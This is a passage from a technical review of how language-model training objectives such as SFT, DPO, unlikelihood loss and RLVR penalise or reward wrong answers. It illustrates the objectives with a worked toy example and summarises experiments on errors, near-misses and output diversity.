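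Using equal step sizes doesn't make the comparison fair, because a second SFT step would reduce the probability of an error to 0.167, below the 0.199 left by one penalty step. With enough steps, SFT can make errors on this one prompt as rare as the developer likes, but after two steps the probability of the second valid call would already be down to 0.111.

The result also depends on which wrong answer is penalised. Penalising the nonsense instead of the invented call raises the total probability of the valid calls to 0.717, but the second valid call and the invented call end up equally likely, at 0.251 each. Only penalising the invented call, which is a near-miss, separates the two.

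### How the losses scale the penalty

Penalising log p, where p is the probability of the bad answer, lowers that answer's logit by 1 − p per step, so the decrease is largest when p is close to zero. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), multiplies this decrease by p/(1 − p), so the logit falls by p instead. For the invented call, the logit falls by 0.25 instead of 0.75. At a probability of 0.01, it would fall by 0.01 instead of 0.99.

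Welleck and colleagues combine this penalty with SFT. SFT lowers the logits of the bystanders, meaning the answers that are neither target nor negative example, while the penalty raises them. With a penalty weight of α, the logit of bystander i changes by −pᵢ(1 − αp/(1 − p)), where pᵢ is the bystander's probability and p is the bad answer's. If α is 1, bystander logits fall unless p is at least one half. In the library example, setting α to 3 leaves the bystander logits unchanged and reproduces the DPO-type step.

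DPO itself multiplies that step by a weight. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as

β σ( β log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) − β log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) )

The weight is large when the model favours the rejected answer over the preferred one more than the reference does. At the start of training both logarithms are zero, so with β = 0.1 the weight is 0.05. It halves only once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown about 59,000-fold, which is less extreme than it sounds for an answer of several hundred tokens. The weight depends on the ratio and not on how rare the rejected answer is, so DPO can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model would almost never give.

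Hong and colleagues' ORPO adds a pairwise penalty to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. The penalty's weight includes the factor 1/(1 + odds ratio), where an answer with probability p has odds p/(1 − p), and the ratio is the preferred answer's odds divided by the rejected answer's. This factor approaches zero as the rejected answer's probability does, so the penalty fades, as it does in unlikelihood training.

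In RLVR, the strength of a penalty also depends on how often the model gives the answer. Averaged over many samples, one step changes each answer's logit by the answer's probability times its weight. With the GRPO weights for the library example, the invented call's logit falls by 0.25 × 1.36, or 0.34. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.001 gets almost no penalty on average because the model rarely samples it, although the penalty is strong when it does.

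### What a penalty promotes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split RLVR into a part that rewards correct answers and a part that penalises incorrect ones. When the model samples a token y in an incorrect answer, they find that the penalty changes the logits in proportion to

−p_y(1 − p_y) for the sampled token

+pᵢp_y for every other token i

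For a token in a correct answer, the signs reverse. The common factor p_y comes from differentiating the probability. The loss Zhu and colleagues trained with divides by the probability under the model that produced the samples, which cancels p_y at the start of each round and leaves the factors 1 − p_y and pᵢ. A derivation for GRPO in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) has the same form without p_y. Zhu and colleagues draw three properties from the formula.

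The penalty on each token is scaled by 1 − p_y, so it has little effect on tokens the model predicts with near certainty. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. Incorrect answers consist mostly of ordinary words and grammar, so this scaling protects what the model learned in pretraining, but a low-probability token still takes nearly the full penalty.

The freed probability goes to the other tokens according to how likely they already were. An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely, does not do this. In the library example, it would lower the demonstrated call's logit by 0.149, raise the nonsense token's by 0.101, and raise the other two by only 0.024 each. However, redistribution by likelihood helps only if the model's existing ranking is good. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the likeliest alternative gets the largest increase, whether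 or not it is correct. This contributes to the squeezing effect, in which penalties concentrate probability on the answer that was already most likely.

In on-policy training, the penalty stops once the model no longer samples incorrect answers. Training on a fixed list of incorrect answers keeps penalising them after the model has stopped producing them. Even on-policy, the automatic stop is an incomplete safeguard. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined when they trained on penalties alone for hundreds of steps, and that keeping a small reward for correct answers prevented this.

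### Does SFT contain a penalty?

SFT lowers the logit of every token other than the target, because those logits are all in the denominator of the target's probability. Hong and colleagues overlook this when they claim that SFT has no direct penalty because its formula multiplies the log-probabilities of tokens outside the target by zero. But the penalty doesn't depend on validity, so the logit of a valid alternative falls as much as that of an equally likely invalid one. Li and colleagues make this complaint about the sentence "I like coffee", where training also pushes down "tea".

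Their remedy shows how hard it is to protect valid alternatives without knowing which answers are valid. In its simplest version, training takes probability only from the model's top choice and stops once the target becomes the top choice. The demonstrated library call is already the top choice, so training would change nothing. The second valid call and the invented one would both stay at 0.25.

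An answer's probability can rise even when its logit falls. Suppose the demonstrated call has probability 0.05, another valid call has 0.60, and 35 invented calls have 0.01 each. An SFT step of size 1 lowers the other valid call's logit by 0.60 but each invented call's by only 0.01. The total probability of valid calls falls from 0.65 to 0.57 and exceeds 0.65 only after the third step. Training on a correct but unusual answer can therefore make errors more common for a while.

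*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem for a simplified RLVR step and shows that the updates to sampled tokens, correct or incorrect, never reduce the total probability of correct tokens. The side effect on unsampled tokens can reduce that total if rewards outweigh penalties in the batch and a few correct tokens hold most of the unsampled probability. Drawing more samples shrinks this effect, because a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)ᴺ to it on average, where N is the number of samples. For a valid call with probability 0.25, going from four samples to sixteen reduces the contribution by a factor of about 30.

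Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from a set of paired dialogue responses, and the rejected answers became more likely too. The softmax calculation for a single prompt cannot explain most of this rise. Once two answers differ in a token, the model predicts their later tokens from different contexts. If the logits for each context could change independently, training on one answer would leave the probabilities of the other's later tokens unchanged. The rise more likely occurs because the model uses the same weights in every context.

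### The case for more correct data

When SFT trains on many correct answers to the same prompt, it no longer treats all alternatives alike. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loss by the distribution it drives the model to match. Each logit changes by the target probability minus the current one. With a single demonstration, the target is 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else. If rejection sampling keeps both valid library calls, their targets are the 0.62 and 0.38 calculated earlier. One step then raises the probability of the second valid call from 0.25 to 0.268 and lowers that of the invented call to 0.182.

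The average SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution equals that of the data source. If the source never produces invalid answers, a model at the minimum does not either. With such a source, a model that puts probability v on invalid answers has an average loss at least −log(1 − v) above the minimum, so a model within 0.01 of the minimum gives invalid answers at most 1% of the time. This average is over the whole source, including prompts outside the training set, so a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee a low rate of invalid answers.

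Filtering can reproduce a penalty exactly. Xie and colleagues' formula shows that the target of the unlikelihood loss is the model's current distribution with the bad answer removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. In the library example, the targets are 0.53, 0.33, 0 and 0.13. A developer who samples from the current model, discards the invented call and runs SFT on the rest trains towards the same target and, with enough samples, takes the same step. But the penalty on log p has a target of −0.5 for the invented call, which no model can reach.

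The two halves of RLVR also have the same effect on average. In Zhu and colleagues' definitions, one objective maximises the total probability of correct answers and the other minimises the total probability of incorrect ones. These totals add up to one, so the objectives have the same gradient. Averaged over all possible samples, either one changes the library logits by +0.14, +0.0875, −0.1625 and −0.065. Yet models trained on rewards alone lost much more variety than models trained on penalties alone. The difference must come from using few samples at a time, eight per prompt in their case, and from other details of the training. With few samples, rewarding one valid answer lowers the probability of valid answers the model did not sample, whereas penalising an error raises it.

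The objection to positive-only training is therefore about limited data and generalisation. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about variety, which they measure by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt match. They prove that this probability differs between model and source by at most the square root of the model's excess loss. They then fine-tuned four small models on answers to three opinion surveys. In three of the models, answers initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median match rate for every model and survey was within 10% of the human rate. Smaller datasets could widen the gap, and one model that started near the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate before falling back towards it. Fine-tuning on accepted solutions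 to programming problems also brought the variety of generated programs closer to that of human-written ones, but the comparison measured only the programs' structure, not whether they worked.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested generalisation by training models on mathematics and evaluating them on twelve other reasoning tasks. RLVR raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse, but with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RLVR had used, it came close. It matched RLVR only when the researchers also trained it to imitate about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, which they suggest still contain sound intermediate steps. The result supports the case for more data, but the SFT that matched RLVR was not trained on correct answers alone. Some of its training answers also came from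 the RLVR model, which had learned from penalties.

### What shared weights change

In a real network, a training step on one answer also changes the logits of other answers. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) shows that the size of the effect on another answer depends on how similarly the two answers' logits respond to changes in the weights. For example, training a handwritten-digit classifier on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

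To illustrate this with the library example, suppose the demonstrated call and the invented one begin with the same word, and a shared weight for that word adds to both logits. An SFT step on the demonstrated call raises the shared weight by 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The invented call's logit now rises by 0.10 overall, while the second valid call's falls by 0.25. These two calls started with equal probabilities, but after the step the invented call has a probability of 0.173 and the second valid call 0.122.

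The effect also carries over to new prompts. Suppose that on another prompt, the only answer beginning with that word is an invented call with probability 0.25. The step raises that probability to 0.32. If the two valid calls had shared the word instead, the same step would have favoured valid calls. Positive-only training can therefore teach a model to distinguish valid answers from errors when valid answers resemble one another more than they resemble errors. Near-misses are hard to distinguish because they look so much like valid answers.

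Penalties spread in the same way. With the shared weight, a penalty on the invented call raises the demonstrated call's logit by only 0.05 instead of 0.40. On a new prompt, it lowers the logit of any call that begins with the word, including valid ones. In the DPO-type step, the two changes to the shared weight cancel, so the update depends only on the differences between the two calls. This is a reason to pair a near-miss with the correct answer it resembles, though real answers rarely differ in just one respect.

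Ren and Sutherland observed both effects in language models. During SFT on preferred answers, the rejected answers to the same prompts at first became more likely, and later less likely. They explain that similarity raises the probability of related answers while normalisation lowers that of all alternatives, and that the first effect weakens as the model learns the target. Random reorderings of the preferred answers' words, which the network represents very differently from the originals, became less likely from the start. During DPO, on prompts from the training set, rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although the training data contained neither.

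## What happens to wrong answers when only right ones are taught

Training on correct answers alone makes wrong answers less likely only as a side effect, and a wrong answer's similarity to a right one can cancel that effect. Experiments in engineering design show most clearly how much of the effect remains in practice, because an explicit constraint determines which outputs are valid.

### Designs with a known boundary

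*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained only on valid designs with models also trained on invalid ones. A bike frame with disconnected tubes, for example, is invalid however realistic it looks, and a program can detect the fault. Most of the tests used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random noise into designs and a discriminator learns to tell those designs from the real ones in the training set. The generator improves by producing designs that the discriminator classifies as real. Regenwetter and colleagues added invalid designs as a third class, so the generator also had to avoid designs that the discriminator would classify as invalid.

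The paper's most striking result comes from two artificial problems in which a model generates points in a plane. In the first, the valid points form clusters, each with an invalid hole at its centre. In the second, the valid points are spread evenly around many circular holes. The table shows the share of generated points that were invalid, averaged over four training runs.

| Training data | Clusters with holes | Even spread with holes |
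|---|---|---|
| 1,000 valid | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 4,000 valid | 11.6% | 3.2% |
| 16,000 valid | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 valid, 1,000 invalid | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,000 valid, 1,000 invalid | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 4,000 valid, 4,000 invalid | 0.5% | 0.7% |

On the first problem, training on a mixed set of 2,000 points led to one sixth as many invalid outputs as training on 16,000 valid points. Increasing the valid data sixteenfold brought no improvement. On the second problem, valid data stopped helping after 4,000 points. Network size cannot explain these plateaus, since a network of the same size made far fewer errors once it had invalid examples. The result is compatible with Rittler and Chaudhuri's guarantee for valid data, because that guarantee applies to maximum likelihood with a class of models that contains the true distribution, and a GAN does not maximise likelihood.

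The gains were smaller on twelve real engineering tasks. The three-class GAN produced significantly fewer invalid designs than an ordinary GAN on eight of them. For car bodies in impact tests, the rate fell from 4.8% to 3.8%. For ship hulls it fell only from 94.0% to 92.1%, so the model was unreliable with or without invalid examples. An older method, which puts invalid and generated designs in one class, had a lower rate of invalid designs than the three-class GAN on eight tasks. But on four tasks it reproduced the range of valid designs significantly less well than the ordinary GAN. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that a generator that keeps well away from invalid designs also avoids valid ones close to the boundary.

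These GANs learned everything from their training sets. A pretrained language model has already learned a good deal about what is valid, so it might need less help from incorrect examples.

### Rejected answers during fine-tuning

In a 2024 pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues trained the small model OPT-350M on preferred replies alone. Rejected replies became more likely too, despite the model's pretraining, and some became more likely than the preferred ones. Hong and colleagues blame the lack of a penalty, but they also note that training was moving the model towards dialogue in general, and both kinds of reply are dialogue. A rejected reply is not necessarily wrong, since the label means only that someone preferred the other one.

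Ren and Sutherland tracked such probabilities for longer and for more kinds of answer. They fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers, with several passes through the data. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of various answers to 500 of the training prompts. The rejected answers and ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred answers both became slightly more likely at first and less likely later. SFT therefore did eventually make the rejected answers less likely, but it also made good alternatives less likely.

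One group of wrong answers, the preferred answers to other questions in the training set, kept growing more likely throughout training. Preferred answers from the test set, which the model never trained on, grew more likely only at first. Learning an answer to one question therefore made the model more likely to give it in reply to others. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the false statements fine-tuned models make, where a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

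These measurements cover particular texts rather than errors in general. Even the preferred answers had an average log-probability of about −130 at one stage, or roughly one chance in 10⁵⁶ of the model producing that exact text, so a rise in the probability of one equally long wrong answer is weak evidence of how often the model errs.

### Learning from wrong answers separately

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the contribution of wrong answers from that of right ones. They trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on the same base model, Mistral-7B. Both adapters used the ordinary SFT loss, but one learned from questions paired with correct answers and the other from questions paired with incorrect answers. The score of a candidate answer a to a question q is

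score(a) = log p⁺(a | q) − log p⁻(a | q)

where p⁺ is the probability from the adapter trained on correct answers and p⁻ the probability from the other one. The combined model, which they named Likra, picks the candidate with the highest score. No training step penalises a wrong answer here. The second adapter makes wrong answers more likely, and the subtraction then counts that against them.

One of the questions asks which substance is a compound. The correct answer is table salt, while salt water, a mixture, is a near-miss. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the first adapter gives table salt a probability of 0.30 and salt water 0.35, and the second gives them 0.15 and 0.45. The first adapter alone would choose salt water. Likra's scores are log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for table salt and log(0.35/0.45) = −0.25 for salt water, so it chooses table salt.

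Hamdan and Yuret used two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has 6,615 school science questions for training and 1,172 for testing. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the right continuation of a short description. For each training question, they picked one incorrect option at random as the wrong answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
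| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

With Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, most of Likra's gain came between 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Likra also did about as well when the base model, without fine-tuning, replaced the adapter trained on correct answers, so the correct answers contributed little.

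Penalising incorrect options from the same question worked better than penalising answers to other science questions or unrelated sentence endings from HellaSwag. But even the unrelated endings brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than training on correct answers alone achieved.

Hamdan and Yuret measured each adapter's probabilities for answers to the test questions. Training on correct answers made correct answers more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but it barely lowered the probability of the most likely incorrect option. The adapter trained on wrong answers made incorrect options much more likely and correct answers less likely, although it had never seen a correct answer during fine-tuning. It must therefore have learned some feature that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones and carries over to new questions.

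Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already encoded the answers. This is plausible, since wrong answers to a few hundred questions can hardly supply the facts needed for a thousand others. But the result with unrelated endings suggests that part of the gain has a simpler cause. Some phrases are likely whatever the question is, and subtracting a second adapter's log-probability removes some of that advantage, even if the adapter has learned nothing about validity. This could explain the improvement to 70%, though not the further 11 points from near-misses. A separate weakness is that a language model wrote HellaSwag's incorrect endings, so the second adapter may have learned to recognise machine-written text.

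The experiment also covers only multiple choice, where someone has already listed the plausible errors. Likra is hard to use for generating text because it has to compare two models' scores for a finished answer. It does well at what Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, the task of telling valid outputs from errors. The experiment does not show how often a single model trained with a penalty would generate errors. Hamdan and Yuret recommend Likra for checking answers and detecting false statements.

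### Variety among the answers

Positive-only training can also make a model's answers more alike. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models for ten passes over about 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 kept rising during training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

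The two measures can move in opposite directions when a model becomes more consistent on each problem. Suppose it solves each of two problems half the time, so pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@4 is 0.94. After training, it always solves the first problem and solves the second one time in five. Pass@1 has risen to 0.60, but pass@4 has dropped to 0.80. Dang and colleagues prove that average pass@k, for k of at least 2, is no higher than

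1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the error rate across problems. In the example, m falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but v rises from 0 to 0.16, so the limit on pass@4 drops from 0.94 to 0.90.

The fine-tuned models' success rates on individual test problems moved towards either 0 or 1. Dang and colleagues attribute this split to the models settling on one answer per problem, whether it is right or wrong. Training on correct answers alone can therefore reduce the average error rate and still make particular wrong answers more likely. The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader set of 114,000 examples, where pass@k rose more slowly instead of falling. Variety also shrinks in RLVR, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that this loss of variety spreads from solved questions to unsolved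 ones.

The same narrowing appears outside mathematics. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions and measured how much the answers to each prompt overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. For short stories, overlap rose from 9–14 to 22–25 in five models. In the sixth, Qwen-3-8B, it started at 25 and fell slightly. On a second set of short prompts, overlap rose in all six. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' answers higher in quality, so some of the lost variety was probably incoherent text.

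Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the loss of errors from the loss of good alternatives. They studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning. SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Another version was made by giving that model further SFT on data from more sources. This additional positive-only training restored some of the variety, leaving it 38% below the base model's.

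On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues then measured variety again among correct answers alone. This variety would not have fallen if the models had merely stopped making errors. For following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained, so most of it was narrowing among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. These models had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning, but in the version trained on two teachers, nearly all the loss had occurred during SFT.

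A model that gives a narrower range of answers is no more accurate when it has settled on a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every model was less accurate when its most frequent answer out of 16 was used than when it answered once. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the models converging on the misconception.

### An unlearned boundary or too little data?

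Small samples alone can cause a loss of variety. Suppose half the people in a population answer yes to a question and half answer no, but a small training set contains 70% of one answer. A model fitted to it gives two matching answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.50 in the population. Another training set may lean the other way, but the model fitted to that one is just as repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues express the average excess over many training sets as

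average of C(q) − C(p) = Σ Var(qᵢ) + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ

Here C is the probability that two answers match, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the source and the model give to answer i. The bias bᵢ is the average of qᵢ over the training sets, minus pᵢ. The first two terms are never negative, so random variation and bias both add to repetition. The last term can have either sign, so a model can also be more varied than its source. In the example there is no bias, and the variance accounts for the whole excess of 0.08.

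All three terms shrink as the data grow and the model approaches the source. In the programming experiment of Skobelev and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the variety of two models towards the human level and raised that of the other two. SFT therefore does not inherently make a model less varied than its source, provided there are enough training data and they represent the source well.

Other remedies for lost variety don't need wrong answers either. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from the same SFT run. The averaged model recovered almost all the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1. Klypa and Cherednichenko changed the loss to give less weight to tokens the model already predicts well and to discourage extreme confidence. This brought the overlap between stories back to 10–13, with only a small drop in quality compared with ordinary SFT.

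Restoring variety does not by itself remove errors, however. Klypa and Cherednichenko also applied their loss to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which then solved more problems at least once but produced more wrong answers overall. On one benchmark, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 30.9% to 38.6%, while the average success rate fell from 15.1% to 14.7%. On an easier benchmark, that share rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while the average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

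A shortage of data does not easily explain near-misses. In the problem of clusters with holes, using sixteen times as many valid points did not change the error rate. If accuracy on ARC-Challenge continued to rise by less than one point with each doubling of the number of questions, reaching Likra's 81% with correct answers alone would take at least 15 more doublings, or over 200 million questions. That extrapolation is crude, and Likra's advantage comes partly from its scoring method. Still, both experiments suggest that correct examples can be inefficient for teaching a model which plausible outputs to avoid.

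Neither experiment rules out that a language model could learn the boundary from correct answers alone. The first used GANs with no prior knowledge, and the second trained on one correct answer per question. Training on correct answers alone reduced errors on new questions in several of these studies, including the one by Dang and colleagues, where pass@1 kept rising. A more decisive test would give a language model increasing numbers of varied correct answers and measure how often it produces near-misses on new prompts.

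Hamdan and Yuret's results also suggest that the boundary may not be "unlearned". Their base model apparently had much of the knowledge needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities did not reflect it. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) attributes the trade-off between validity and variety to two such faults, one in how a model ranks its options and the other in how sharply it concentrates probability on the top ones. It does not establish which stage of training causes them. The two faults need different remedies. If a model ranks every valid call above the invented one but puts nearly all its probability on the first, spreading the probability more evenly restores variety with little loss of validity. If the invented call ranks above a valid one, flattening the distribution alone leaves them in the wrong order.

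## Experiments that separate rewarding right answers from penalising wrong ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally rewards a model's correct answers and penalises its incorrect ones in the same update. In 2025, several research groups separated the two by training one copy of a model on rewards alone and another on penalties alone. In mathematics, where the starting models could often find the right answer, first-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts in both copies, but the penalised copy kept more variety in its answers. On puzzles that the starting models could barely solve, only the copy trained on rewards improved.

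### Rewards and penalties in isolation

Zhu and colleagues scored each correct answer +1 and each incorrect one −1, so the training objective is the sum of a reward part and a penalty part. They trained one model on the reward part alone and another on the penalty part alone, both starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. For comparison, they also ran GRPO and PPO, which both learn from correct and incorrect answers. PPO is the older algorithm and uses a second network to estimate the expected score.

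The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a set of 30 harder ones.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
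| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties plus rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training that only penalised wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. Penalising an answer moves probability to the model's other likely answers. On MATH these were often right, since the model before this training solved nearly every problem at least once in 256 attempts.

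Training with rewards alone raised first-attempt accuracy almost as much but made the model less likely to solve a problem within several attempts. With four attempts per problem, it already solved fewer problems than the untrained model (81.6% against 83.7%). The penalised model matched or beat the untrained one at every number of attempts tested. Dang and colleagues had found a similar trade-off between first-attempt and multiple-attempt accuracy in supervised fine-tuning.

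Penalties had a small lead on the first attempt, but it did not extend to the other tests. Rewards alone did better on AIME 2025 and on a set of 40 problems from another 2023 competition, where they scored 62.6% against 60.9% for penalties alone. The consistent difference between the two signals is therefore in variety. Entropy on test problems fell quickly under rewards alone and stayed close to its starting level under penalties alone.

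Qwen3-4B can answer directly or reason at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode and found that penalties alone, but not rewards alone, brought its accuracy close to what it achieves with long reasoning. This may be because rewards reinforce the short solutions the model already gives, while penalties still allow longer ones.

The last row of the table shows the mixture that Zhu and colleagues recommend, which keeps the penalties at full strength and multiplies the rewards by 0.1. It had the best or joint best score on MATH for every number of attempts up to 64. Its lead over GRPO on AIME 2025, 56.7% to 50.0%, amounts to only two of the 30 problems. The comparison also lacks a run with the same loss but equal weights for rewards and penalties. GRPO and PPO included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the runs on rewards or penalties alone did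 not, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference.

The small reward also prevents the decline that begins after hundreds of updates on penalties alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on penalties alone might serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Sharpening and discovery

In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They compared rewards alone and penalties alone with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. The results depended heavily on the starting model.

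Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues had used, improved with either rewards for right answers or penalties for wrong ones, but improved more with both. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning samples got worse with either alone and improved steadily only with both. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, failed differently with each alone. With only rewards, its score dropped sharply, then recovered as it learned to guess answers without working through the problem. With only penalties, its score fluctuated and it eventually produced garbled characters, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens and some of it went to irrelevant ones.

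The garbled text shows that high entropy is not good in itself. Tang and colleagues trained models with penalties alone and found that only Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept a pass@32 comparable to DAPO's. They conclude that the earlier result holds only for certain models.

They also introduced two measures based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens. Sharpening is the share of n-grams in the model's current answers that have appeared in its earlier correct answers. Discovery is the share that have not appeared in any earlier answer. If 70 of an answer's 100 n-grams appeared in earlier correct answers and 20 are new, its sharpening is 0.70 and its discovery is 0.20. The other 10 appeared only in earlier incorrect answers.

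Training with rewards alone produced the most sharpening, and training with penalties alone produced the most discovery. DAPO fell between them on both measures. Rewards also shortened the answers, while penalties lengthened them. These findings support the view that rewards make a model repeat what has worked and penalties make it try other things. But discovery counts any new sequence, even garbled text, so a high score cannot show that a model has learned a new way to solve problems.

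Tang and colleagues multiplied the weight of either the rewards or the penalties by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that the effects were gradual. The ratio between the two weights determined how training went, so doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties. The model did best on validation problems when rewards had half the weight of penalties. Zhu and colleagues had also weighted penalties more heavily than rewards, but by ten to one.

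The effect of a signal on variety also depends on which tokens it acts on. Penalties raised entropy when they fell on tokens the model had considered likely, and lowered it when they fell on tokens that were already unlikely. Rewards showed the opposite pattern, with rewards for unlikely tokens in correct answers raising entropy. The library example from earlier sections shows the same effect for penalties. One penalty step on the nonsense call lowers the entropy of the four calls from 1.29 to 1.16. If the most likely call had been the wrong one, penalising it would have raised the entropy to 1.32. The general rule that rewards narrow a model and penalties keep it varied therefore holds on average over many tokens.

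Tang and colleagues turned this finding into a training method that gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and to likely tokens in incorrect ones. The method reduces this extra weight as training proceeds, because keeping it too long can make performance collapse.

### Tasks the model cannot yet do

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues added Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the conference version of their paper, and they report in its abstract that penalties alone consistently improved performance. Even so, they recommend the weighted mixture for models that start with strong prior knowledge, and give Qwen as an example.

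Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method*, tested this condition directly by training Qwen2.5-7B and the same Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles, with 300 updates per run. They compared the full method, again DAPO, with one version that ignored incorrect answers and another that ignored correct ones. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and on puzzles from two collections, SynLogic and KOR-Bench.

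| Model and test | Before training | Both signals | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KOR-Bench logic | 28.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 28.0 |

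On the SynLogic puzzles, penalties alone produced no improvement, and rewards alone produced a little over half of the full improvement. Penalties may have failed because each one rules out only one of many wrong answers. If a puzzle has 67 equally likely answers and only one is right, the model has a 1.49% chance of success. A penalty that eliminated one wrong answer would raise that chance only to 1.52%, because the rest of the freed probability would go to other wrong answers. A single correct sample identifies the right answer, and rewarding it raises that answer's probability directly.

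Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.6% on the SynLogic puzzles when trained with both rewards and penalties, compared with 24.8% with rewards alone. Penalties can therefore help considerably once the model has learned from rewards what a correct solution looks like. But in mathematics, they added less than one percentage point to Qwen's first-attempt accuracy.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well a model's existing abilities match the task, which they measure with pass@k before training. This explanation fits the puzzle results better than the results for Llama on mathematics. They class Llama as a weak match for mathematics, yet penalties alone improved its MATH-500 score by 4.4 points, slightly more than rewards alone did.

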